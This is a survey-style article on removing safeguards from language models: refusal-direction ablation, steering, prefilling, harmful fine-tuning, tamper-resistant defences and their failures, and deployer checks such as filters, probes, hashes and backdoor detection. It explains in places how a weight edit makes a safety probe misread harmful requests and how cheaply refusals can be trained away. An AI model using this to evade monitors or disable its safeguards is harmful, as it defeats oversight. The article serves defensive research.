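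In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identify the neurons that matter most for safety and gradually switch them off during further training, so that the model has to learn new ways to refuse. At the end they switch the old neurons back on. They scored answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a detailed harmful one. With the refusal direction removed, the training lowered the average score from 0.75 to 0.05 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.80 to 0.08 on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0.57 to 0.30 on Llama 3.2 3B. The trained models rarely refused harmless questions, but the training data included questions from the same collection, which made this test easier.

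Other defences are meant to hide the direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the rest of the network to work with them. This raised the refusal score after the edit by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. The score rose by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, but that model lost more of its ability, and the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same. Young also mentions a defence that plants decoy signals for the attacker to remove, which cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

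Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the calculation that produces the direction. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along r, and let v₁ and v₂ be their variances, which measure how widely each group is spread. The separability of the groups is

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂).

With averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 1, d is 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training brings the averages to 3.5 and 2.5, d falls to 0.5, and the difference between the averages reveals much less. A model could reach this point by no longer distinguishing the two groups at all, but it would then lose the ability to refuse. To prevent this, INSEP also trains the model to keep giving its original refusals and helpful answers, so the refusals have to depend on something other than position along r.

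Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights to remove refusal. Because a model that answers everything with gibberish would look perfectly safe, they scored each defence by

(1 − H) × Q × K,

where H is the average harm under attack, Q is the lowest of three measures of how well the model answers, and K is the share of its MMLU score that it keeps. One defence had a harm score of just 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but it did so by refusing 86% of harmless requests. Its Q could not exceed 0.14, so neither could its overall score.

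INSEP averaged 0.80 and the undefended models 0.47. Each of the six other defences scored below the undefended model at least once. ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is missing, did so most often, in five of eight cases. According to Young, ReFAT's original evaluation reported that it cut attack success from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. A defence that works on the model its developers chose may have no effect on another model, or may harm it.

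The same caution applies to INSEP. Its developers designed the scoring, and the attackers calculated their directions largely from requests used to train INSEP. The developers also didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, the kind of attack that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined. Neither INSEP nor *Addition by Subtraction* covers an attacker who retrains the weights. Defences against retraining don't seem to stop this edit either. Young cites a study in which it succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models with such defences, compared with 99% without them.

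### Newer models

Developers of recent open-weight models might have made refusal harder to remove, on purpose or by accident. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, including Gemma 2 and 4 and recent Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models. Young applied several versions of the edit to each model and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused.

Newer models showed no general trend toward resisting the edits more or less than older ones. Averaged across the methods that remove directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. For another type of edit, which doesn't depend on a direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. The newer OLMo model resisted the removal of directions much better than its predecessor, but not the other edit. Its greater resistance to the removal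 of directions was the only difference within a pair that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair, the refusal rate typically changed by about nine points, and once by 25.

A determined person could probably remove more refusals than these figures suggest, because Young gave every edit a fixed budget. Of eight edited models that other people had published, four refused less than Young's best version of the same model. But even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer isn't always useful to an attacker. A classifier judged only about three quarters of the answers from the edited larger models to be harmful.

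### Other ways to intervene while a model runs

Removing a direction is one of several ways to make a model comply without disguising the request. They differ in the access they require.

An attacker can steer a model towards complying by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one from them while the model runs. This needs white-box access, or at least control of the software that runs the model.

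A model turns each token into a vector before processing it. An attacker with white-box access can supply vectors directly, including ones that no text can produce, such as a vector halfway between those for "cat" and "dog".

An attacker can fix the start of the reply by supplying an agreeable opening for the model to continue. This doesn't need white-box access if the service lets customers write the beginning of a reply, as DeepSeek's API does. The attack was fairly weak against an undefended Qwen 2.5 7B, where Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.10, compared with 0.80 for removing the refusal direction.

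An attacker can change the settings or rules for choosing each token so that the model is less likely to refuse. Hong and colleagues note that this requires access to those settings or to token probabilities, but not to the weights.

With every method except the second, the attacker can leave the request exactly as a naive user would write it. The second adds extra vectors, which the attacker can place beside the request without changing its words.

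## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Unlike removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning can also teach a model skills that the released version lacked. Developers who publish a model's weights therefore have to consider what other people could train it to do. In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of this question for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

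Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Few developers seem to have done anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. Testing only the released version can be misleading. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats only because it refused to answer.

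The study assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, relevant training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but too little money to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's team played this attacker. To remove refusals, the team used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general benchmarks. To increase the model's dangerous abilities, the team trained one version to do biology tasks using a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

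Nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI gave particular attention to what the release would add to the models people could already use. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Another comparison was with o3, OpenAI's own closed reasoning model, in a version that did not refuse biology requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after malicious training, it would presumably be below that level too.

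| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
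| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on the long answers but worse at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had built a training set for that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model use a browser, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars could probably achieve a good part of that improvement.

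Malicious training achieved very little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After the training, the model's score on professional-level challenges was slightly higher, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. The models usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and abandoning a promising approach too early. Three other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

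The team also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

### How the results bore on the release

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly, but not substantially, to the biological capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI says this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study alone did not establish how risky the release was.

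The team did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have underestimated what a real attacker could get out of the model, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Comparing each release with existing models also has a weakness. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release looks acceptable, but open models can still reach a dangerous level over time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

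The conclusion about gpt-oss may not apply to newer open-weight models. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If that gap held, open-weight models would have reached a similar level by about March 2026.

### Why a little training is enough

Fine-tuning and GCG can reduce the same loss in different ways. Write θ for the model's weights, x for a request and y for the reply the attacker wants. The loss is

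L = −log p(y | x, θ).

GCG leaves θ alone and searches for a better x. Fine-tuning leaves x alone and changes the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L.

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each weight, and η scales each update to the weights. An update, usually based on a small batch of examples, is called a step. Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance by how many steps it withstands.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can change how a model responds to very different requests, because the examples all train it to answer instead of refusing. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot was trained on thousands of novels and then trained not to give away their endings. Someone fine-tunes it on ten conversations in which it reveals the murderer in ten other books. These conversations teach it little about novels, but they train it to answer such questions, and it can then reveal that the gardener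 is the murderer because it learned this in its earlier training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of this effect, in which fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Research on model internals supports this explanation. Removing one direction is often enough to stop refusals, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite studies in which disabling a few thousand neurons stopped them too, with little effect on other abilities. Training can probably change such a concentrated mechanism easily.

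*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made the problem widely known. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the 2023 experiments compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model.

The 2023 paper also found that harmless training data could weaken safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A likely reason is that a typical set of harmless examples contains no refusals, so training on it reinforces answering and partly undoes what the model learned about when to refuse. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could make it less safe and not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

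### Tests on 21 open-weight models

Newer models are not much harder to retrain. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Eight of the attacks changed the weights, and two of those used only harmless data. The team tried 40 variants of each attack on each model.

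They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, a search for the most compliant model can produce a useless one, as when one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was usually the most effective method, but its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller effect. For Llama 3 8B, the average harm score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

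Larger models were no better protected. With only 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues raised the harm score to 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B. They trained a small number of added weights instead of the whole model, which takes little computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this method removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

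### When a provider does the training

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, the retrained copy stays on the provider's servers. The provider therefore has several opportunities to stop an attack, all of which it would lose by publishing the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights misses the main weakness, because most commercial developers also offer fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* agrees that safeguards can be removed through either kind of access, but points out that removing them is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

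A provider can inspect the training data before fine-tuning the model. Crude attacks should be easy to catch, because the provider sees all the examples together. If a checker recognises only half of openly harmful examples and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses every one in a set of ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. However, researchers have built training sets that passed moderation and still produced harmful models, so data inspection alone can fail.

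The provider can also add safety examples to the customer's data during training, and afterwards it can test the finished copy, repair it or refuse to deploy it. The test can miss problems, since a model that refuses every plain request in it may still comply with other requests. The provider also has to test each new copy, which adds to the cost of the service.

The provider can also keep monitoring the customer's account and filtering the fine-tuned copy's prompts and replies, though a probe fitted to the original model may not work on the copy. UK AISI still warns that access to fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

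### Training a model to resist retraining

Once a model's weights are public, any remaining safeguard has to be part of the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that aims to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. TAR first disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use its knowledge of the subject. It then trains the model against simulated attackers.

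In each round, the training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would. It measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, the program minimises

λ₁ × average of D(A(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ).

D is high when the attack has restored dangerous knowledge, and R is high when the unattacked model has lost general ability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

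The choice of D mattered. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for a few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Training the model to remain highly uncertain about the next token of dangerous text, even after an attack, worked better.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but not the material itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

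| Subject | No defence | RMU: before and after attacks | TAR: before and after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

TAR was much more resistant, but accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked on 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The developers also reported that some attacks, including ones that train only a few added weights, succeeded more often. This is a serious weakness because these attacks are among those that need the least compute.

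### Repeating the experiments

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes activations for harmful questions towards random noise. By then, TAR's developers claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used the developers' models and code wherever possible.

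They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score on biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored more than 60%, close to the undefended model. The original results were within the range of the repeated ones, so the developers had reported them correctly but had not shown how much the results varied.

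An attacker can keep trying and use the best result. If an attack has a 30% chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

An average over many runs, or a single failed run, can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is. The tests of RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

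They also found evidence that the first version of TAR hid knowledge instead of removing it. Even before anyone had fine-tuned the model, its score on the biology questions rose from about 25% in the standard test format to above 45% in the format that Llama 3 normally uses for conversations. The developers separately released a second version without this weakness. But that version often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored only 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original did.

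Much of TAR's remaining resistance seemed to come from instability at the start of an attacker's fine-tuning, when the first few updates were so large that they damaged the model. Qi and colleagues avoided this with a steadier training run. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, and the defence had mainly made the model harder to train.

They recommend that developers say exactly which attacks a safeguard can resist. Safe manufacturers already do this. One common rating means that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A safeguard that prevents accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning could also be useful, as long as nobody presents it as protection against a determined attacker.

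### Recent benchmarks for tampering

Work published in 2026 mostly supports these criticisms. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and found none that withstood all the attacks without ruining the model. TAR lowered the average harm score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing on ten-option questions, without preventing most of the harm.

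The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. After the team tuned one of them, it reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This suggests such defences may be worth having on a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the training and screen the data, which it can't do when an attacker has downloaded the model.

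Hossain and colleagues also cite a review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which observed that developers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while even the best defences lasted only several hundred in independent tests.

A safeguard that survives fine-tuning might still fail against simpler attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a defence meant to make a model destroy itself under harmful training. Without any training, removing the refusal direction or supplying the start of the reply succeeded on 16% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the model and test. The paper proposes adding refusal removal to the attacks used to train defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete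 measure, because someone who runs a model can change its prompts or activations with fewer resources.

*TamperTest*, another new benchmark, measures a model throughout fine-tuning and summarises its resistance in one number. Tests that measure the model only at the beginning and end would rate a safeguard that failed after ten steps the same as one that failed after 5,000, although the attacker would have needed more fine-tuning to remove the second.

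### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

TAR is meant to hide knowledge that the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on the same amount of text but with different filters.

The first filter looked for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. In the strictest version, the team removed every document with two or more. In a milder version, the team ran a small classifier on some of these documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the team saw no loss of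 ability outside biology.

The team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. The models' knowledge of the subject remained low after 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens, more than ten times the training that the best existing safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text.

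Missing knowledge is harder to restore, as the detective-novel chatbot illustrates. Ten examples are enough to make the chatbot reveal an ending it learned in training. If it was never trained on the novel, the same ten examples will stop it from refusing, but its answer will be a guess, and the attacker would need to teach it the plot. Similarly, a few dozen examples can stop a model from refusing to discuss viruses, but they can't contain everything a virologist knows.

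This table shows how much further training the main safeguards withstood, and where they failed.

| Safeguard | Withstood in its developers' tests | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Very little | Ten examples were enough on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| RepNoise | 10,000 harmful examples | Some repeats of the same attack with shuffled data |
| TAR | Hundreds of steps, later as many as 5,000 | Repeats of the same attacks, and attacks without training |
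| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt |

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. As well as filtering out hazardous material, it roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. It then removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two models performed about equally well in biology. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain, so a filter probably has to remove nearly all the relevant ones.

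### What filtering cannot prevent

A model that lacks information can still use it if the user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each accompanied by a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

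How much this matters depends on what help the attacker needs. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model's help to read it. But a model might still help a novice understand a paper, combine it with others or work out why an experiment failed. The test covered only facts already in the text, so it did not measure how much a filtered model would help with those tasks.

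Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models that other researchers trained on data without toxic text could still produce it and were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anything. By the same reasoning, filtering may be less useful for preventing cyberattacks. Gpt-oss failed at cyberattacks mainly because of general weaknesses, and a developer can't remove programming and planning from the training data without making the model much less useful.

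The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make the truth even harder to restore. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. The false documents may have taught the models more about biology in general, which would have improved their guesses.

The main results come from small models that the team had not trained to hold conversations, and from multiple-choice questions, which measure danger imperfectly. On the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but even the improved test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack. Although its own researchers took part, UK AISI describes the evidence for filtering as early and says it is unclear how precise and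 effective filtering can be in practice.

### The cost of restoring what was removed

O'Brien and colleagues are also cautious about the 10,000 steps. An attacker who can run 100 steps already has the skills and equipment to run thousands more, at little extra cost. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at around $200.

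The essay then asks how strong a safeguard would have to be to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, so that governments and others have time to prepare. Cheaper hardware alone reduces the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Including better training methods, the factor is about 4.2. Over three years the cost would fall by

1.4³ ≈ 2.7 or 4.2³ ≈ 74.

The safeguard would therefore have to cost about $27,000 to break today in the first case and $740,000 in the second.

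Larger models cost more to fine-tune, which might help. The essay assumes that the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with the number of parameters N as

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ.

With C₀ = $200 for a model of seven billion parameters, reaching $27,000 for a model ten times as large requires 10ᵏ = 135, or k of about 2.1, so the cost would have to grow faster than the square of the model's size. The essay reports finding no published measurement of k for any safeguard, and suggests that k may be low because larger models learn from fewer examples. The cost also has an upper limit, since nobody would pay more to break a safeguard than to train a similar model without one.

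These figures cover only computing, and good data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble because it requires rarer expertise. That could be an obstacle for a lone attacker, but only one attacker has to overcome it, because they can then share the data or the retrained weights with everyone else.

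## What each kind of attack means for a deployer

Once someone has shared retrained weights, anyone can get harmful answers from them by asking plainly. Whether a deployer can stop such a request, or even learn of it, depends on where the model runs and who controls the checks around it. Suppose a user sends the same undisguised harmful request to a model in five settings: a closed model on its provider's servers, a hosted model that the user has fine-tuned through the provider's service, an open-weight model behind a company's own filters, a server that someone has tampered with, and a copy on the user's own machine.

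The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four capabilities an attacker may have. Query access means sending inputs to a model and, on some services, adjusting how it picks tokens. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will read, as in prompt injection. Training data control means inserting or changing some of the examples a developer trains on. Model control means changing the weights, and NIST includes both fine-tuning services and downloadable weights here because both let an attacker remove refusals. A deployer has to treat these two differently, because a provider that does the fine-tuning still holds the resulting copy.

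### One plain request in five settings

A user of a hosted closed model can only query it. The model will usually refuse a plain harmful request, and the provider's filters check both the request and any reply. The user can reword the request but can't change the weights, the filters or the provider's records, which link the text to an account. If the model still answers a harmful request, the provider can fix the fault for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

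A user who has fine-tuned the model may have a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. The provider's filters still apply, and these requests are easier to recognise than most jailbreaks because they are in plain words. The provider also has more evidence than usual, because it holds the training examples and the retrained copy as well as the conversation. It can delete the copy and close the account, but it can't easily repair the underlying weakness, so it has to check every new copy.

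A company that hosts an open-weight model also gives its customers only query access, and its unaltered copy will normally refuse a plainly worded harmful request. But an attacker can download the same weights, search for a working prompt privately, and send the company only the finished one. This avoids the long trail of failed attempts that such a search usually leaves on a closed service. If the company uses a published filter such as Llama Guard without changing it, the attacker can test prompts against that too. The company is safer if it keeps part of its defence private, for example by training its own filter.

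Running the weights also gives the company more ways to defend itself. Xu, Hu and colleagues distinguish defenders who can only check or change a model's inputs and outputs from those who can retrain it or monitor its activations. A company that builds on another firm's API is normally limited to inputs and outputs, while one that hosts an open-weight model can do all of these things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, counts it as a benefit of open weights that the original provider can't change or withdraw a model that people depend on. But this also means the provider can't send out fixes automatically, so the company has to install them itself.

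In the fourth setting, someone has altered the weights or the serving software on a deployer's own server. This could be an intruder, an employee, or a supplier who changed the model before the deployer downloaded it. The model now answers the plain request it used to refuse. A filter on a separate machine can still block the request, and logs kept on a separate machine will record it, but the attacker may have disabled any filters or logs on the same server. Other evidence includes changed files, login records and an unexplained drop in refusals. The deployer can restore a clean copy if it has kept one, but it also has to find out how the attacker got in.

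Attackers who run a model on hardware they control can leave out the filter, write their own system prompt and reverse the safety training. The developer has no record of their requests. Any remaining evidence is indirect, such as a download record, a bill for rented computers if the model is too large for a home machine, or the effects of how the attacker uses the answer. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

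| Setting | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can't reach | What trace remains | Can the deployer patch the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Inputs, and sometimes the settings for picking tokens | Weights, filters, records | Prompts, replies and flags linked to an account | Yes, for all users at once |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | Inputs and, through training examples, the weights of a copy | Original model, filters, records | The same, plus the training examples and the retrained copy | It can delete the copy, but must check each new one |
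| Open-weight model behind a company's filters | Inputs to the service, and everything in a practice copy | The company's own copy, filters and records | Prompts, replies and flags, but perhaps no failed attempts | Yes on its own servers, but not elsewhere |
| Altered server | Weights, serving software and anything else on that machine | Filters and records on separate machines | Changed files, login records, missing refusals, requests in separate logs | Yes, by restoring a clean copy and closing the way in |
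| Attacker's own machine | Everything | Nothing | Download or rental records, and the effects of later misuse | No |

### Detecting disguise and detecting harmful content

Whether a deployer can detect an attack depends on what its filters look for, as well as on whether the attack changes the prompt or the model's internals. Some filters look for disguise, such as improbable tokens, encoded text or attempts to override instructions. Others look for harmful content, however the user expresses it.

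InjecGuard looks for signs of disguise, and plain requests have none, which is why it missed so many of them in Xin and colleagues' test. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, caught nearly all of them. Plain requests are the easiest kind for a content filter to catch, and whether it catches them doesn't depend on whether the model behind it would have refused. The claim is also too optimistic about prompt attacks, since fluent ones can escape both kinds of filter.

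Altering the model gets the attacker past its refusals but does not help a plain request get past the input filter. The attacker can also disguise the request, which is easier than an ordinary jailbreak because the disguise has to fool only the filters, not the model's safety training.

Filters also cover only some subjects, as FAR.AI's baseline runs showed. For the rest, the model's refusal is the only protection, and an internal attack removes it.

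An internal attack is therefore detectable if someone other than the attacker runs a content filter that covers the subject of the request. A deployer can arrange this in four of the five settings, but no one but the attacker can run a filter on the attacker's own machine.

### Why a probe can misread an altered model

A probe that reads activations depends on the model staying the same. Suppose that a probe gives the activations a the score z = w · a + b, and that someone then removes the refusal direction r from the model. The new score is

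z′ = z − (w · r)(r · a).

The change depends on how much the probe relies on r and how far the original activations extended along r. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (5, 2), so r · a was 4.6. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −5 gives z = 2 before the edit, or an 88% probability of harm. Since w · r is 1.4, the edit lowers z to 2 − 1.4 × 4.6 = −4.44, or about 1%. The probe now classifies the same request as harmless.

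A probe whose weights are at right angles to r would not be affected in this way, because w · r would be zero. A probe that had learned to recognise harm rather than refusal might also survive the edit fairly well. But later layers also receive altered inputs, so their activations can change in other directions. The formula does not predict how often probes will fail.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally shift a probe's scores. Suppose that the scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve and that the deployer has set the threshold so that 0.05% of them exceed it. If fine-tuning raises all the scores by one standard deviation, that share rises to about 1.1%, or 22 times as many false alarms. If it lowers them by the same amount, and the scores on attacks follow a similar bell curve, a probe that caught 84% of attacks would catch only half. A provider should therefore run stored harmful and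 harmless exchanges through each fine-tuned copy, and reset the threshold or retrain the probe if the scores have moved.

This doesn't help if the deployer is unaware of the change. The danger is greatest in a system like Anthropic's, where a probe decides which exchanges the larger classifier will check. If the probe rates everything as harmless, the classifier receives nothing. A deployer can limit the damage by also sending the classifier a small random sample of traffic. With a 1% sample, the chance that 500 harmful requests would all escape it is

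0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

The classifier could still misjudge the requests it receives, and most of them would get an answer before the deployer noticed. But the sample would probably show that something was wrong.

### Protecting and checking the model

The most important way for the developer of a closed model to prevent internal attacks is to keep the weights secret. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's checks. Developers can encrypt stored weights, restrict who can use them, and limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

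A deployer also needs to know that it is running the model it meant to run. It can check by comparing its file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check for training data, because some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace what was there.

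A hash alone is little use if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash. Developers can prevent this with a digital signature, which they create with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The deployer needs to get the public key from a source it trusts. Each time the server starts, the deployer should check everything that affects the model's behaviour, including any added weights from fine-tuning, the default system prompt and the serving software.

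A valid signature proves who signed a file, but it doesn't prove that the file is safe. A supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular word or phrase, and then sign the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a phrase can act as a universal jailbreak, and that researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning and further safety training. Ordinary software scans won't find a backdoor in the weights. Researchers are trying to find backdoors by studying models' internals, or to detect the trigger phrase when someone uses it.

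File checks also miss changes that an intruder makes while the model is running, because the stored files stay the same. An intruder who controls a server can also make it report the expected hash. The deployer should therefore run some checks from another machine. One option is to regularly send plain harmful test requests, with the filters bypassed, to see whether the model itself still refuses. Removing the refusal direction reduced Llama 2 7B's refusals from 100% to about 20%. If the tests were independent, a model altered this way would refuse ten in a row about once in ten million times. But a model with a backdoor could pass every test, because the tests would not contain the trigger.

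It is just as important to run the filters on separate machines. If all traffic has to pass through a filter server with its own passwords and logs, someone who breaks into the model server still can't switch the filter off. A text classifier can work this way because it needs only the prompt and the reply. A probe is harder to separate because it reads activations sent by the model server, and an intruder there could send false ones.

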